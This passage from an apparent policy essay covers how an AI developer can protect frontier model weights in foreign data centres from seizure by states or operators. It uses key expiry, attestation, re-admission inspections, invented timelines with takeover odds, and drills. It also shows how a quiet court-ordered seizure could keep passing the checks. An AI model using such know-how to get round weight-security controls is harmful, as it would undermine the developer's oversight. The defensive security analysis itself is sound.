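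Restarting should need wider agreement than stopping. *Deployment Corrections* recounts that during the COVID-19 vaccine trials, a company or its independent safety board could pause a trial, but the trial resumed only after the board had investigated and regulators had reviewed the board's recommendation. *Deployment Corrections* also recommends exceptions to uptime guarantees in contracts, so that penalties do not push a developer into restoring service too soon.

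### A strike and a fire

The first invented timeline is set during a war. It resembles the strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres, except that the building holds a frontier model.

| Hours after the strike | Event | Response under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A drone hits the building and starts a fire. Heartbeats continue. | None |
| 0:20 | The fire service switches off the mains and the generators. Heartbeats stop as the batteries run down. | Ten minutes later, the key service withholds keys. Customers' requests go to other sites. |
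| 1:00 | The operator reports a power fault. Sensors with their own batteries show no voltage, and an engineer outside describes the fire. | The duty officer records the site as without power and tells the home government about the attack. |
| 6:00 | Soldiers close the road and control who enters. | The commander makes an inspection compulsory before re-admission. |
| 13:00 | The sensors' satellite link fails. | None. Every key has expired. |
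| 30:00 | Power returns to part of the building, and 600 servers request keys. A minister asks for service to resume. | The key service refuses, and re-admission begins. |
| 36:00 | On 597 servers, the only change is one restart. Three have unfamiliar GPUs. | The three go into the separate group. An inspector sets out from a neighbouring country. |
| 50:00 | The inspector finds no sign that anyone has opened the other servers. | Ten servers get keys an hour later. |
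| 54:00 | The first servers have run normally. | The remaining servers, except the three, get keys. |

The rules work well on the first day. Nobody has to establish within minutes whether the cause is a fault, an attack or a seizure, because the power cut has already removed the decrypted weights and the key service will not allow them to be restored. This works only if every hall has lost power.

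Soldiers at the entrance are hard to interpret, since armies also guard bombed buildings for innocent reasons. In the wartime example, the odds that a given silence meant a takeover were 1 to 2,000. Even if armed control of the entrance were ten times more likely in a takeover than in an ordinary emergency, the odds would rise only to 1 to 200. Those odds still justify an inspection when the alternative is sending readable weights into the building.

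The inspection is expensive because the developer loses about $200,000 an hour for the 24 hours between the return of power and the return of service, a total of $4.8 million. That is nearly as much as a needless revocation of a working site would cost. An inspector already based in the region could have saved much of that money.

### A quiet legal order

The second timeline takes place in peacetime. A court orders the operator to admit a ministry's engineers, follow their instructions and tell nobody. The site never loses contact, so the odds start from the chance that a takeover has begun within the past 30 days. At a risk of 0.5% a year, those odds are about 1 to 2,400. The likelihood ratios are invented.

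| Hours after the order | Event | Odds of a takeover | Response under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineers arrive. Heartbeats and customer traffic stay normal. | 1 to 2,400 | None |
| 6 | Every server has requested a new key since the order. | 1 to 2,400 | The key service issues them all. |
| 20 | Two servers restart. The repair records blame memory faults. | 1 to 2,400 | Both pass attestation and get keys. |
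| 30 | Door sensors record a long night visit that is missing from the maintenance calendar (ratio 3). | 1 to 800 | The duty officer asks the operator, who blames a contractor. |
| 53 | An engineer misses a scheduled call (ratio 5). | 1 to 160 | The duty officer shortens keys to two hours. |
| 168 | The operator's weekly statement that it has received no secret orders fails to arrive (ratio 10). | 1 to 16 | The odds pass 1 to 100, and the commander has two hours to decide. |

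The duty officer has nothing to investigate for the first 30 hours. By hour 53, the developer's own key service has renewed every server's key eight times, which has kept the model running for the ministry. Making the keys expire sooner does not help, because the link works and the servers still pass the checks.

When the odds of a takeover pass the threshold, the right decision depends on when control changed, which the commander does not know. At the loss rate assumed earlier, a 6% probability of takeover justifies revoking if control changed a day ago, but not if it changed a week ago. The rules use the same threshold in both cases.

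The order might also be a narrow demand for one customer's records, which is not a takeover. Stopping the site would then cost about $5 million and look like retaliation against a court. At odds of 1 to 16, a better response might be to replace the newest model with an older one, ask the operator a formal question under the contract, and send an inspector. The commander can do all of this within the two hours, but needs a second signature to delay the stop.

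This timeline is also fairly favorable to the developer. If the engineer had made the call and the operator had sent its usual statement, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 800, and no rule would have required a response. The developer can compensate only with measures that don't depend on an alarm. It could inspect the site at irregular intervals and keep its most valuable models out of countries whose governments can issue such orders in secret. A host government can refuse an inspector a visa, but the refusal would be some evidence of a takeover.

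### Drills

A developer can test some of this procedure without a crisis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's commitment to regular safety drills for fast-moving emergencies. Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate the theft of a model, partly to find out who actually has the authority to act.

In a planned disconnection, the developer and the operator agree to cut ten servers off for 12 hours and check that each one erases its weights on time. At $400 per server per hour, the lost revenue is at most $48,000. The servers then go through re-admission, which shows how long each check takes and which records are missing.

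The refusal also needs testing. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a system that was meant to reject updates signed with a revoked key. Its first version accepted a signature from any trusted key but checked only whether the key named in the update had been revoked, so an update signed with the revoked key passed if it named the current one. The researchers found the flaw during a review, fixed it and repeated their security tests. A developer's drill should include key requests from servers it has revoked, and some of those requests should use false identifiers.

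Unannounced tests should involve only staff at home, because taking part could be dangerous for employees in the host state. A small team feeds invented signs into a copy of the monitoring system at night or during a holiday, and a supervisor makes sure that no real keys change.

For each drill and each real silence, the developer should record:

- the time from the first sign until someone noticed it
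- the time from then until someone with authority decided
- the decision, the odds written down beforehand, and the true cause
- the time until the site was back in full service

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of an incident and comparing the response with targets set in advance. The reviewers should count both needless stops and missed takeovers, and note cases where the staff reached the right answer for a bad reason.

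The hypothetical site goes silent 20 times a year, so real silences will soon show how often the staff raise false alarms. There is no similar record of takeovers, so the developer has to invent test cases. A team that misses 14% of simulated takeovers would still catch all 20 in a drill about one time in 20, so a perfect score would not rule out a miss rate that high. The result also applies only to the kinds of takeover that the drill's designers thought of.
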